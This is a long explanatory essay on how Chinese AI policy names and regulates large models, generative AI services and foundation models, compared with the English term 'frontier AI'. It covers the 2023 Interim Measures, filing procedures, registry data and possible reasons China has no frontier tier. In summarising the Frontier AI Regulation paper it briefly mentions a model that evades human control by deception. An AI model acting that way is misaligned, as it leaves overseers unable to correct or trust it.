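# Large Models and Frontier AI in Chinese Policy: Which Systems the Rules Name, and Why

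## The Chinese terms and what each one counts

Chinese AI policy often uses different terms from British and American policy for the same systems. Take a public chatbot that runs on a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best in the world. A British or Californian official writing about the model's risks will call it a frontier model. A Chinese official will ordinarily call it a large model (大模型) and the chatbot a generative AI service (生成式人工智能服务). China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办), and its economic planning commission use these terms in their *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). Under the *Guidelines*, government offices that want a large model to answer questions from the public or help draft documents should choose a product that has gone through filing (备案), the procedure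 that a public generative AI service completes before launch. An office that offers such a service itself must follow the rules on generative AI services and take its foundation models (基础模型) from lawful sources.

A rule applies only to the systems its definition covers, so the choice of term determines who has duties. Each of these terms is defined by a different property. A large model is defined by its size and technique, and a generative AI service by the kind of output it produces and by being offered to the public. A foundation model is defined by its place in the supply chain, and frontier AI (前沿人工智能) by its capability relative to the best systems at the time. Some models fall under all four terms and some under only one.

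### Parameters, training compute and open weights

Parameters (参数) are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) defines a model's parameter count as the total number of its learnable variables or weights. *让人工智能『轻装上阵』* (2025), a guide for lay readers in the Shanghai newspaper 新民晚报, lists 7 billion, 175 billion and 671 billion as the counts readers are most likely to see. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters.

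Training compute (C) is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens thus takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A model a tenth of that size trained on ten times as much text takes the same amount, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to compute. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those.

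Translators also render the Chinese word 算力 as "compute", but it usually means processing capacity. 新民晚报 explains it as how fast a language model can work and how complex a task it can handle, and says that training a model in the hundred-billion-parameter class takes at least 3,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The number of chips indicates how quickly a developer can carry out computation, while a threshold in FLOP measures the total computation, whether it is done on many chips in a month or on fewer in a year.

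An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. This separates the model from the service. The developer may offer no service while many other firms build services on the model, and a person who runs it privately provides no service to the public.

### Large models, generative AI services and foundation models

"Large model" is the everyday term, and it is also used to promote industry. In its 2025 Work Report the government promised to support the wide use of large models, according to *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (2025), a survey of generative AI by the China Internet Network Information Center (中国互联网络信息中心). The Internet Society of China (中国互联网协会), an industry association, defines a large model in its standard *人工智能 大规模预训练模型总体技术要求及评估方法* (2025) as a deep-learning model that is trained on a large amount of data, has a complex computing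 structure, and can handle complex tasks and generalise to some degree. According to the standard's notes, the structure is generally based on the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models, and the parameter count depends on the model's function and type of data but is generally at least 100 million (一般不低于1亿).

That floor is low, since DeepSeek-R1 is about 6,700 times as large. It is also not strict, because "generally" allows for smaller models, and other writers put the floor elsewhere. *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设* (陈 and 董, 2025), an article on competition law, refers to billions to trillions of parameters. A survey of the technology by Qin, Gu and colleagues (2025) describes large language models as usually having billions of weights or more. None of these texts attaches a legal duty to crossing the floor.

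Chinese work on large models treats capability as a matter of product quality. 国家市场监督管理总局's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), the national standard on testing large models, was written because users had trouble judging between a hundred-odd products and leaderboards. Testers sort models by the data they handle (text, images, audio or a mixture) and check basic abilities, such as summarising and translating, before enhanced ones, such as mathematical reasoning and writing code. Each ability needs at least 200 test items, and the final result is the average of three runs. Human raters also mark answers from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions, including harmfulness, where the mark depends mainly on whether the model refuses harmful requests. Buyers can use the results to compare products, but no score moves a model into a class with heavier duties.

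The rules that China adopted in 2023 regulate generative AI services. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard with the detailed security requirements, defines such a service as the use of generative AI to provide the public with text, images, audio, video or other content. A provider is any organisation or individual that does this through an interactive or programmable interface. This includes both firms that run chat apps and firms that sell access to their models by API, which lets other companies' software call the model. The drafters mainly had in mind services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

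The Chinese original of 国家市场监督管理总局's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025) sets the same requirements regardless of a model's parameter count or training compute. Its recommended test of a model's output draws on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, whether the model has one billion parameters or a trillion. At least 90 percent of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks, among them incitement to subversion, ethnic discrimination and invasion of privacy. The number of staff who monitor a running service must match the size of the service, but this rule does not depend on the size of the model.

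A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data and that others build products on. The security standard uses the term in this sense. It advises providers to disclose which foundation model their service uses, and assessors treat this as optional. The disclosure is useful because the company that runs a chatbot often did not develop the model behind it.

In practice, Chinese writers blur the distinction between "foundation model" and "large model". 陈 and 董 describe general-purpose large models (通用大模型) as the base models (基座模型) for many fields. The cover of 中国互联网协会's *人工智能通用大模型合规管理体系 指南* (2025), a compliance guide from the same industry association, translates 通用大模型 as "general-purpose foundational model". Some variants come close to the idea of a frontier. A commentary published on 环球网, the Global Times website, highlights base large models (基座大模型) when discussing technological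 rivalry between great powers. 中国信息通信研究院's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), an industry report from a state research institute, describes across-the-board improvement in the core abilities of foundation super-models (基础超级模型). Both passages single out the strongest models for their strategic or industrial value, and neither presents their abilities as a danger.

### Frontier AI in English

The English policy term "frontier AI" identifies models by how dangerous they could be. It goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a July 2023 white paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* defines frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models" whose dangerous capabilities could be "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples include a model that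 lets a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, produces highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each recipient, has unprecedented cyberattack abilities, or evades human control by deception.

The definition first requires a frontier model to be a foundation model, a term taken from earlier work for any model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. This excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones, but includes a foundation model that someone could fine-tune into a severe danger in one narrow field. The definition uses "could" deliberately, because many of the proposed safeguards come before anyone knows what a model can do, and waiting for proof of a dangerous ability would defeat them.

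To recognise such a model in advance, the paper suggests that regulators look at foundation models that advance the state of the art. As an initial way of finding those, it suggests looking at models trained with more than some very large amount of compute. The paper treats compute as a proxy and expects it to become less reliable, since good data and new algorithms can produce the same performance with less compute. It also concedes that its definition is not precise enough to serve as law.

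A model can be judged by whether it is among the best systems or by whether it is dangerous, and the two tests can give different results. The first compares it with other models, so a model that passes today will fail in a few years without losing any of its abilities. It does not become less dangerous just because better models appear. Anderljung and colleagues write that once some systems have shown dangerous capabilities, it will be possible to identify training runs likely to produce the same capabilities without reaching the state of the art. One of their three reasons for regulating is that models can spread quickly and escape their safeguards. Open release makes the difference between the tests more important, because a model that anyone can download remains in circulation after better ones have overtaken it.

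### Four systems under four terms

The differences are easiest to see on particular systems.

| System | Large model (大模型) | Generative AI service (生成式人工智能服务) | Foundation model (基础模型) | Frontier AI (前沿人工智能) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small public chatbot | Usually | Yes | Only the model under it, if broadly trained | No |
| Huge general model used only inside a laboratory | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if it rivals the best |
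| Narrow biology model | Depends on size and generality | Only if the public can generate content with it | No | No |
| Agent built on another firm's model | Only the model under it | Yes, if it generates content for the public | Only the model under it | Only the model under it, if it rivals the best |

A public chatbot with a few hundred million parameters counts as a generative AI service and carries the full set of content duties, though nobody would call it frontier AI. A laboratory model does not count as a generative AI service while its developer keeps it from the public, even if it is the most capable system in the country. Under Anderljung and colleagues' approach, oversight of such a model might begin before training, with a risk assessment.

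A biology model can be dangerous and still be too narrow to count as frontier AI. Researchers once set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. "Frontier AI Regulation" would leave such a system to more targeted regulation. Whether it counts as a large model depends on how much weight one gives to the requirement that a large model generalise.

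An agent (智能体) is a system that carries out tasks in several steps on a user's behalf, often using another company's model. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), an article on the Chinese vocabulary for agents, says that Chinese law already covers agentic systems if they qualify as generative AI or recommendation algorithms. In those cases, the firm that builds the agent is the service provider, though it may know little about how the underlying model was trained. Up to October 2025, direct references to agents had appeared in standards and specifications.

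### What 前沿 ordinarily means

The Chinese for "frontier AI" is 前沿人工智能, and 前沿 was a common word long before it acquired this use. The entry *前沿* in the Chinese dictionary 漢典 gives its basic sense as the foremost edge of a defensive position and, by extension, the front line of any struggle. ChinesePod's *前沿* adds the frontier of science and technology. HanyuGuide's *前沿* uses the word as praise in its example sentence, 这项技术处于世界前沿 ("this technology is at the world's forefront").

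Writing about AI usually uses 前沿 in its scientific sense. The newspaper guide to parameters ran on a page headed 科技前沿, roughly "the cutting edge of science and technology". The survey by Qin and colleagues appeared in a journal column for 前沿 research on large models and their typical applications. The public lecture *大模型概念、技术与应用实践* (林, 2026) has a chapter called "Large models: the frontier of AI" (大模型：人工智能的前沿), which uses the term for large models as a class, including modest ones.

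A Chinese reader can therefore naturally take 前沿人工智能 to mean cutting-edge AI, or advanced AI research of the sort that a science ministry funds. Neither the Chinese characters nor the English word "frontier" suggests a hazard. That meaning comes from the definition that Anderljung and his co-authors gave the term, and readers who don't know the definition are left with the ordinary meaning. A Chinese text that uses 前沿 without defining it or mentioning severe risk is thus weak evidence that its drafters had the regulatory category in mind. The same caution applies to the Chinese versions of international summit texts, from the Bletchley meeting of November 2023 onwards.

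### The ranks of Chinese instruments

How much any of these terms matters also depends on the document it appears in. Laws (法律), which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes, rank highest, followed by the administrative regulations (行政法规) of the State Council, China's cabinet. Below these are departmental rules (部门规章), which ministries and agencies issue, often as "measures" (办法). The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法) are departmental rules, which seven bodies led by the CAC issued as a joint order in July 2023. All three types of document bind the people they address, but drafts of them do not, however detailed.

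Chinese national standards carry the letters GB, and those marked GB/T are recommendations. DigiChina describes such standards as soft law, generally nonbinding unless specified otherwise. The security standard for generative AI services is a GB/T document that took effect in November 2025. The translators of the State Administration for Market Regulation text doubt how far its stricter measures can be enforced in such a competitive industry. The standard probably still influences companies more than its status as a recommendation suggests, because its drafters wrote it to support filing, and a company that needs to complete filing has good reason to meet it.

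Technical guidance ranks lower. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, publishes technical documents and practice guides that can later become standards, as the security standard did from a TC260 document of February 2024. The CAC's guidelines for government offices are also guidance, described in their text as a "work orientation and basic reference", though many of their sentences read like orders. Industry associations issue their own standards (团体标准), such as the one with the floor of 100 million parameters, which are voluntary for members and others.

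Voluntary frameworks come last, whether they are from an official committee or a laboratory. Chinese publications do not always distinguish them from the rest. The China Internet Network Information Center (中国互联网络信息中心) lists the Interim Measures, a government guide to writing AI standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架) together as "policy documents". Regulators can suspend a service that seriously breaches the Measures, but the Framework gives them no such power.

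## 2021 to 2024: from large models to rules for public generative AI services

Chinese researchers and companies were using the term 大模型 ("large model") by 2021, but China's first rule on generative AI, issued in 2023, did not use it. The drafters built on earlier regulations for online content, which covered services that reach the public.

### How 大模型 spread from research

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 北京智源人工智能研究院), a research institute, released two versions of its WuDao (悟道) model in 2021. *Beijing launches China's first super-large intelligent model system* (Xinhua Silk Road, 2021) covered the first version, which was launched on 22 March. WuDao 2.0 followed on 1 June. *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布* (华, 2021), a report for the Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), called it a 超大规模智能模型 ("ultra-large-scale intelligent model") with 1.75 trillion parameters. In the same article,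 BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江), used the shorter term 大模型 ("large model") when he described large models plus large computing power (大模型+大算力) as a feasible route to general AI. He also compared large models to power stations that turn data, their fuel, into intelligence for every kind of application.

The main claim made for WuDao was its size. 华 reported that it had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, the 2020 language model from the American company OpenAI, and more than the 1.6 trillion in Google's Switch Transformer. The comparison with GPT-3 probably overstates the gap, because WuDao's developers relied on FastMoE, their own software for training mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

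The Chinese term for large models took time to settle. *“源1.0”大模型技术白皮书*, a white paper from the computing company Inspur (浪潮), dates from August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its title uses 大模型 ("large model"), but most of its chapter headings call the same system, which has 245.7 billion parameters, a 巨量模型 ("massive model").

Stanford researchers coined the English term "foundation model" in August 2021, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). They rejected "language model" as too narrow, since some of these models handle images or other data. They also rejected "general-purpose model", because it does not convey that the model is unfinished and needs adaptation. They chose "foundation" to describe a model's role as the incomplete base of many other products, and to warn that products built on a flawed model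 inherit its flaws.

Zhang had used 大模型 more than two months earlier, so the Chinese term did not begin as a translation of Stanford's "foundation model". Chinese researchers later matched the two terms. In *A Roadmap for Big Model*, a BAAI survey with about a hundred authors, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2022) write that the foundation model "is called Big Model in the Chinese context". Tang Jie (唐杰), who designed the survey, had also led WuDao's development, according to Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*.

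Yuan and colleagues define a big model as a deep neural network with a large number of parameters, pre-trained on large unlabelled datasets, but they don't say how many parameters are enough. Their list of important models that handle both text and images runs from WuDao 2.0 down to BriVL, a BAAI model with one billion parameters. They repeat Stanford's warning that models adapted from a foundation model inherit its defects, so they knew the English term was meant to convey that other systems depend on the model. The Chinese term 大模型 ("big model") doesn't convey this, and on its own it gives a reader no reason to ask which other products depend on the model.

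By mid-2023, writing for general readers also treated 大模型 ("large model") and "foundation model" as equivalent terms. *人工智能大模型* (2023), an essay in the Hong Kong journal 二十一世紀, glosses 大模型 in English as "foundation model" and gives 基礎模型 as another name for it. It adds that the minimum size for a large model, 100 million parameters, keeps rising, and that the "ultra-large" models (超大模型) of earlier years are now simply large models. A regulator who wanted to impose duties on large models in 2023 would therefore have had to set a size threshold first.

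### The rules on recommendation and deep synthesis

The CAC approached generative AI as a regulator of online information. In October 2017 it published rules on security assessments of new technologies in internet news services (互联网新闻信息服务新技术新应用安全评估管理规定), which took effect that December. They introduced an assessment whose level depended on a technology's bearing on news and public opinion (新闻舆论属性), its capacity to mobilise society (社会动员能力), and the resulting content risks. In November 2018 another regulation extended the assessment from news to internet information services with the same two properties. The *Blue Paper Report on Large Model Governance (2023)* (2023) by CAICT, a state research institute under the industry ministry, traces the security assessment of generative AI to these two regulations and describes concern about content as their core starting point.

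The Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services (互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定) took effect on 1 March 2022 and apply to anyone who uses recommendation algorithms to provide internet information services in mainland China. The Provisions require online news platforms to intervene in what their algorithms recommend (Zou and Zhang, 2025, *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*). Users may turn recommendations off, delete the tags a platform has attached to them, and ask for an explanation when an algorithm significantly affects their interests.

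The Provisions use "recommendation" more broadly than people do in ordinary speech. They list algorithms that generate or synthesise content (生成合成类) first, before those that push personalised content to users. A firm that generated text for the public could therefore already have had duties under the Provisions, although they are best known for their effect on news feeds.

The rules on deep synthesis (深度合成) followed on 10 January 2023, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *中国人工智能监管新规* (2023). Deep synthesis is the use of deep learning and similar methods to generate or alter text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Zou and Zhang write that the drafters preferred this neutral technical term to the politically charged "deepfakes".

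The deep synthesis rules affected chatbots before China's generative AI rules took effect. On 31 July 2023 the operator of a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), an analysis from the law firm Han Kun (汉坤), quotes the operator telling a developer that its app lacked the licences needed to operate in China and that the developer should seek advice on complying with the deep synthesis rules.

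Both regulations impose duties on the firms that run or technically support an online service. Neither needed a category for the underlying model, because the harm the drafters had in mind occurs when content reaches people. The generative AI rules kept this focus on the service.

### From the April draft to the July text

The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is an English translation of the draft, with a note on the draft's novel rules about training data and the accuracy of generated content. The CAC adopted a revised text on 23 May, less than two weeks after comments closed, and spent the remaining time before issuing the Interim Measures getting the agreement of six other bodies. The gazette text is dated 10 July, and the Measures took effect on 15 August.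 Zou and Zhang contrast this pace with that of national laws, which can take several years, and describe interim rules as a way for lawmakers to test an approach before legislating at a higher level.

Cai Peng's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (2023), from the law firm Zhong Lun (中伦), compares the draft and the final text side by side. The changes that matter most for scope are in Articles 2, 17 and 22 and in two new articles on classification and grading.

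Article 2 of the draft applied to those who "develop or use" (研发、利用) generative AI products and serve the public in mainland China. A company could read this to mean that its duties began when it trained a model it planned to release. The final version drops development and covers only the service to the public. A new paragraph exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or apply the technology without offering it to the mainland public.

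In *平衡与发展*, another Han Kun analysis, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) write that the exemption for development greatly reduced the compliance burden during research. The exemption for internal use reassured companies that wanted their staff to work with generative AI. Zou and Zhang describe the draft as not restricted to public-facing services. This slightly overstates the draft's scope, because the draft sentence did mention service to the public. The final text may have resolved doubt about whether the rules covered research, rather than removed a clear duty.

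Article 6 of the draft required anyone to apply to the CAC for a security assessment and file the algorithms involved before offering a generative AI product to the public. Article 17 of the final text limits both duties to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" (具有舆论属性或者社会动员能力), nearly the same words as in the 2017 news rules. The test concerns a service's possible effect on what people believe and do together, so replacing its model with one far better at chemistry or hacking would not change its public-opinion attributes.

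**Article 22** collects definitions that the draft had placed elsewhere. It defines generative AI technology as models and related technology with the ability (能力) to generate content. "Ability" here refers to a kind of output, and the definition sets no minimum level, so it covers weak text generators as well as strong ones. As in the draft, firms that sell access to a model through an API count as providers.

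**Articles 3 and 16.** Article 3 of the Interim Measures provides for "inclusive and prudent" supervision of generative AI services by classification and grading (包容审慎和分类分级监管). Article 16 requires the responsible ministries to write the rules or guidelines for this, based on the technology's characteristics and its use in particular industries and fields. Neither article was in the draft. They give ministries a basis for treating some services more strictly than others, but they list no grades, set no deadline and do not specify whether a grade should depend on a model's abilities, its users or the industry that uses it.

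The revision also softened several duties. The draft gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not produce a forbidden output again. The final text still requires corrective steps such as retraining but drops the time limit. It also requires providers only to take effective measures to improve their training data, rather than guarantee that the data are true and accurate. The drafters removed the Measures' own fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Regulators now impose penalties under other laws, and where those laws have no applicable provision, they can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

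The word 大模型 appears in neither version. The final text uses 基础模型 once, in Article 7, which requires providers to train with data and foundation models from lawful sources. It mentions computing power only in Article 6, which encourages firms to share it and use it efficiently. Article 19 comes closest to letting regulators examine the model itself. When they inspect a service, the provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how its algorithms work. An official could use this power to ask how a very capable model was built, though the article does not call for extra questions about such a model.

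### How filing works

Before launching a chatbot, a company has to find out whether the Measures apply. *外资企业大模型落地中国* (Jincheng Tongda & Neal, 2026), a law firm's guide for foreign companies, starts with the function that the user sees. Software that uses a large model in the background to sort or search may fall outside the rules, but adding a feature for chat, summaries, translation or code can trigger them. The rules normally don't cover a tool that only a company's own staff use.

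Lawyers disagree about whether the Measures cover services for business customers, because the Measures don't define "the public". Some argue that a fixed group of client firms is not the public if access is controlled and use is purely internal. Others would apply the Measures to a standard product that any business can buy, and to services that clients build into products for outside users.

The company must then determine its role in the supply chain. A firm that puts another company's model into an app may also be a provider, and the model developer's filing does not relieve it of its own duties. Four procedures may follow, and people often confuse them.

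| Procedure | Who goes through it | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security assessment (安全评估) | Providers of services able to sway opinion or mobilise people | The service, before launch and after major changes | Article 17 and the 2018 rules |
| Algorithm filing (算法备案) | The same providers | Each algorithm and the products that use it | Article 17 and the 2022 Provisions |
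| Generative AI service filing (备案) | Firms that build their own generative service | The model as the firm offers it to the public | Regulators' practice under the Measures |
| Registration (登记) | Firms whose application directly calls a model that has completed filing | The application or feature | Regulators' practice, through local CAC offices |

CAICT describes algorithm filing as an online form in two parts. The provider first enters basic information, such as the algorithm's name and field of use, and attaches a safety self-assessment and a statement for publication. It then describes the algorithm's data, model and strategy, its risks and how it prevents them. Baidu, for example, filed the algorithm of its Wenxin (文心) large model and linked it to the Wenxin Yiyan chatbot's app and website. After the review, the regulator issues a number, which the company must display prominently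 on its product.

The testing concentrates on content and data. The national standard for these services, from the State Administration for Market Regulation (国家市场监督管理总局), groups its requirements under training data, the model and the provider's safety measures, and an annex sets out reference methods for the assessment. Tests of general ability also existed in 2023, but they were separate from filing. CAICT describes test sets made up mainly of examination questions, and complains of "swiping scores" (刷分), or gaming leaderboards. One large model ranked tenth on the SuperCLUE leaderboard but near the top in a report by the consulting company IDC.

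Registration is the simpler route, because the model underneath has already completed filing. Jincheng Tongda & Neal recommends that foreign companies that don't develop their own model build on a filed one. Mercedes-Benz did this in China with a car assistant that uses a large model from ByteDance. Siemens, by contrast, completed a filing for its own model, 小禹, in December 2025. An application that uses a filed or registered service must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

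The Measures do not mention registration. Jincheng Tongda & Neal infer the distinction between filing and registration from the CAC's published notices and describe it as current regulatory practice. The CAC thus added registration as a lighter requirement without amending the Measures. Which requirement applies depends on whether a firm supplies its own model or calls another company's.

The rules are less definite about new versions. Article 17 requires providers to update or cancel an algorithm filing under the 2022 Provisions. Under the 2018 rules, a provider must submit a new security assessment report before launch when new technology brings a major change to the service. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to keep a register of their AI applications and check each major change, since a different model version, knowledge base, user group or supplier can alter the original legal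 conclusion. Neither their advice nor the Measures specifies an increase in parameters or a test score at which a new version becomes a major change.

### What the registry records show

The lists of filed algorithms and services are unusual public evidence about an AI industry. CAICT reports that by November 2023 the CAC had issued 151 filing numbers for deep synthesis algorithms, 100 of them for generative AI. Service providers received 64 of those 100, and firms that gave them technical support received 36. Beijing, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shanghai accounted for 87 percent of the generative filings. Text generation made up 54 percent, and images, audio and video together made up 38 percent.

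The registry grew quickly after that. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, analysed more than 6,000 records up to November 2025 from two of the registry's datasets. The generative AI service records show who developed or deployed a model, where and when. The deep synthesis records show the specific functions that major developers offer. She left out recommendation algorithms. Qian counts a firm as a developer if it trains a model from scratch or fine-tunes an open-weight one, and as a deployer if it uses a model unchanged, through an API or on its own machines.

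Private companies have dominated both development and deployment since 2023. State-owned firms have a smaller presence, with three models from China Mobile, five from China Telecom and seven from Inspur. Many universities and public bodies build specialised models, such as a civil engineering model from Tongji University and a legal model from Guangxi for dealings with Southeast Asia. State-affiliated deployments also have narrow purposes. Qian found five medical assistants from public hospitals, seven customer service assistants from state-controlled banks and only three entries that resembled agents.

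Qian concludes that most leading developers are pursuing commercial applications and that only a minority, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, focus on large general-purpose text models. The data support the first claim better than the second. A shopping assistant and a company's most powerful model each count as one filing, so the number of filings does not show how a developer divides its computing power. Alibaba, for example, has many commercial filings but could also be putting a large effort into general-purpose models.

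The registry is also a poor record of technical progress. Both datasets track model families, so updates generally don't appear. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models come under a single "DeepSeek" entry from the company's first filing. Qwen and Kimi also have one entry each, despite the many Qwen models Alibaba released in 2025 and the several Kimi models from Moonshot. The deep synthesis filings were supposed to capture updates, but Qian found that only a few developers refiled between 2022 and 2023.

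DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 appears in the registry only through its effect on other firms. Registrations of deployments rose about three months later and those of newly developed models about six months later, which fits reports that companies were rushing to adopt DeepSeek or compete with it. Part of the delay comes from the review, which usually takes two to three months for a deployment and two to five for a newly developed model, so registry dates tend to run about three months late.

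The public lists leave out internal systems, non-public research such as military work, and services overseas. A regulator may know more, since companies submit documents that are not published. But an outsider cannot use the lists to tell when a developer's systems became markedly more capable, and a developer's strongest model may not be listed.

### 大模型 in official guidance

While the binding rules applied to "generative AI services", officials and state researchers went on using the term 大模型 ("large model"). CAICT's November 2023 paper uses it in the title and, three months after the Measures took effect, restates Article 17 as a rule for "large model" services. The change of term makes no difference for a public chatbot built on a large language model, but it misstates the rule for public services built on small models and for large models that have not been released.

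The Cyberspace Administration of China's October 2025 guidelines for government offices use both sets of terms. They encourage departments to try large models in 13 kinds of work, including predicting market risks and natural disasters. The term "large model" refers to what departments buy and use, while the passage on legal duties cites the Interim Measures.

The advice to choose a filed model covers only general tasks. For specialised work such as support for law enforcement, departments may train "vertical" models on their own expert knowledge and data. The guidelines don't require these models to be filed, though they may influence more serious decisions than a drafting assistant does. Instead, they require departments to test models for vulnerabilities and harmful content before launch, keep secrets out of unclassified systems, and confine large models to a supporting role (辅助型). County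 governments should in principle use higher authorities' models rather than build their own.

The guidelines also call for departments to develop a "categorized and graded" system for governing large models in government. Articles 3 and 16 of the Measures had provided for the same approach to generative AI services two years earlier. Like the Measures, the guidelines list no grades, and they leave the departments to decide what should distinguish one grade from another.

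## Why the rules did not single out the most capable models

No Chinese official is on record explaining why the 2023 rules regulate generative AI services and have no separate category for the most capable models. The closest explanation is in the official question-and-answer text on the Interim Measures (《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问), where officials give three reasons for making rules at all. Xi Jinping had told a Politburo meeting to value the development of general AI (通用人工智能), foster innovation and guard against risks. Generative AI had already caused problems with false information, personal data, data security and bias. Rules were also needed to carry out existing laws on cybersecurity, data and scientific progress. The officials then say the rules govern generative AI services, but they don't explain why they chose the service over the model.

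Any explanation of why the rules did not single out the most capable models is partly inference. The possible explanations are the lead regulator's mandate, Chinese habits of rule-making, the state of Chinese technology in 2023, industrial policy, and diplomacy. It is also possible that nobody made a choice. Several of these explanations could be true together.

### The mandate of the lead regulator

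The jurisdictional explanation comes mainly from Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he wrote that the CAC exists to control online content, which made it a logical leader for the first AI rules. He doubted that it could keep that lead if regulation moved on to self-driving vehicles, financial technology or frontier AI research.

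The CAC's authority over content dates from a State Council notice of August 2014, which made it responsible for "Internet Information Content Management Work", in the English translation by DigiChina, *Notice Concerning Empowering the Cyberspace Administration of China to Be Responsible* (2014). Xinhua's *New office to regulate Internet content in China* (2014) reports that false reports and libel were spreading on Chinese social media at the time.

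If this mandate shaped the rules, duties should begin when a system's output reaches the public, and an unreleased model should be exempt however capable it is. The Interim Measures fit both predictions. A rule based on capability should also come from a different part of the government. The draft export-control list of 2026 fits that prediction, since it sets numerical thresholds and the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM, 商务部) is responsible for technology exports.

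The April 2023 draft is harder to reconcile with the view that the CAC's mandate alone set the scope of its rules. 川島 (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes the draft as a control-heavy text that covered services from development to provision. The CAC published it alone, so the agency evidently did not think its mandate barred it from regulating development. The lawyers 段, 蔡 and 金 attribute the later exclusion of research and internal use to public comments. The mandate explains why the CAC worried about content, but the consultation seems to have set the limits of its rules.

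The CAC's remit had also expanded far beyond content between 2020 and 2022, into cybersecurity, data governance and algorithms, as Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in 2025. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) infers from which office received public comments that the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau (网络安全协调局) drafted the generative AI rules. That bureau could plausibly have treated a model's hacking ability as its concern.

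The CAC has also regulated matters with no clear link to content. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu (人物) described how delivery apps' algorithms set delivery times so short that riders ran red lights, and some died. Advisers who worked on the recommendation rules told Sheehan that the public outcry led to the provision protecting such workers. A scare over a dangerous model might have widened the generative AI rules in the same way, but officials listed other kinds of harm in 2023.

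### Small incisions

The second explanation is legislative habit. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for companies, calls China's method a "small-incision" (小切口) approach. Regulators write a targeted rule for one technology, use or emerging risk, and rely on general laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information for the rest. Sheehan calls the same method "vertical and iterative". It is vertical because each rule covers one group of applications, whereas a horizontal law such as the European Union's AI Act tries to cover them all. It is iterative because regulators issue another rule when they find one inadequate.

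The CAC and two ministries signed the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Those rules technically covered most generated text and images, but the drafters had been thinking of fake videos. Labels help viewers recognise a fake video but are less useful for a chatbot's answers, and the rules left out services that run offline. The CAC therefore drafted the generative AI rules, which covered almost the same set of applications.

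Some Chinese scholars defend the method. 沈伟 and 陈徐安黎 (2025), in *人工智能国际法与国内法的双向互动*, value rules for particular settings because they allow a quick response. In Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao Xu (姚旭) of Fudan University argues for "moving fast in small steps", reasoning that the wider effects of something new may take ten years or so to become visible.

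Regulators have kept issuing rules for particular uses, as would be expected if habit drove the choice. According to Legal 500, labelling rules for AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, rules on ethics review in March 2026 and rules on human-like companion services in July 2026. A draft on digital virtual humans was also out for comment. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), by the lawyers 解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西, describes the whole series since 2022 as rules for different application scenarios.

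This explains why China has no general AI law with a tier for advanced models, but not why none of its narrow rules targeted those models. A rule on the few companies that train the largest models would be at least as narrow as one on AI companions.

The difference may be that Chinese regulators have written new rules in response to popular products. They took up recommendation algorithms after the news app Toutiao (今日头条) weakened the party's control over which stories readers saw. They acted on synthetic media after Zao, a face-swapping app, became the most-downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days of its launch in August 2019. ChatGPT prompted the generative AI rules. The frontier category that Anderljung and colleagues proposed is meant to work before anyone knows what a model can do, so regulators who wait for a visible product are unlikely to arrive at it.

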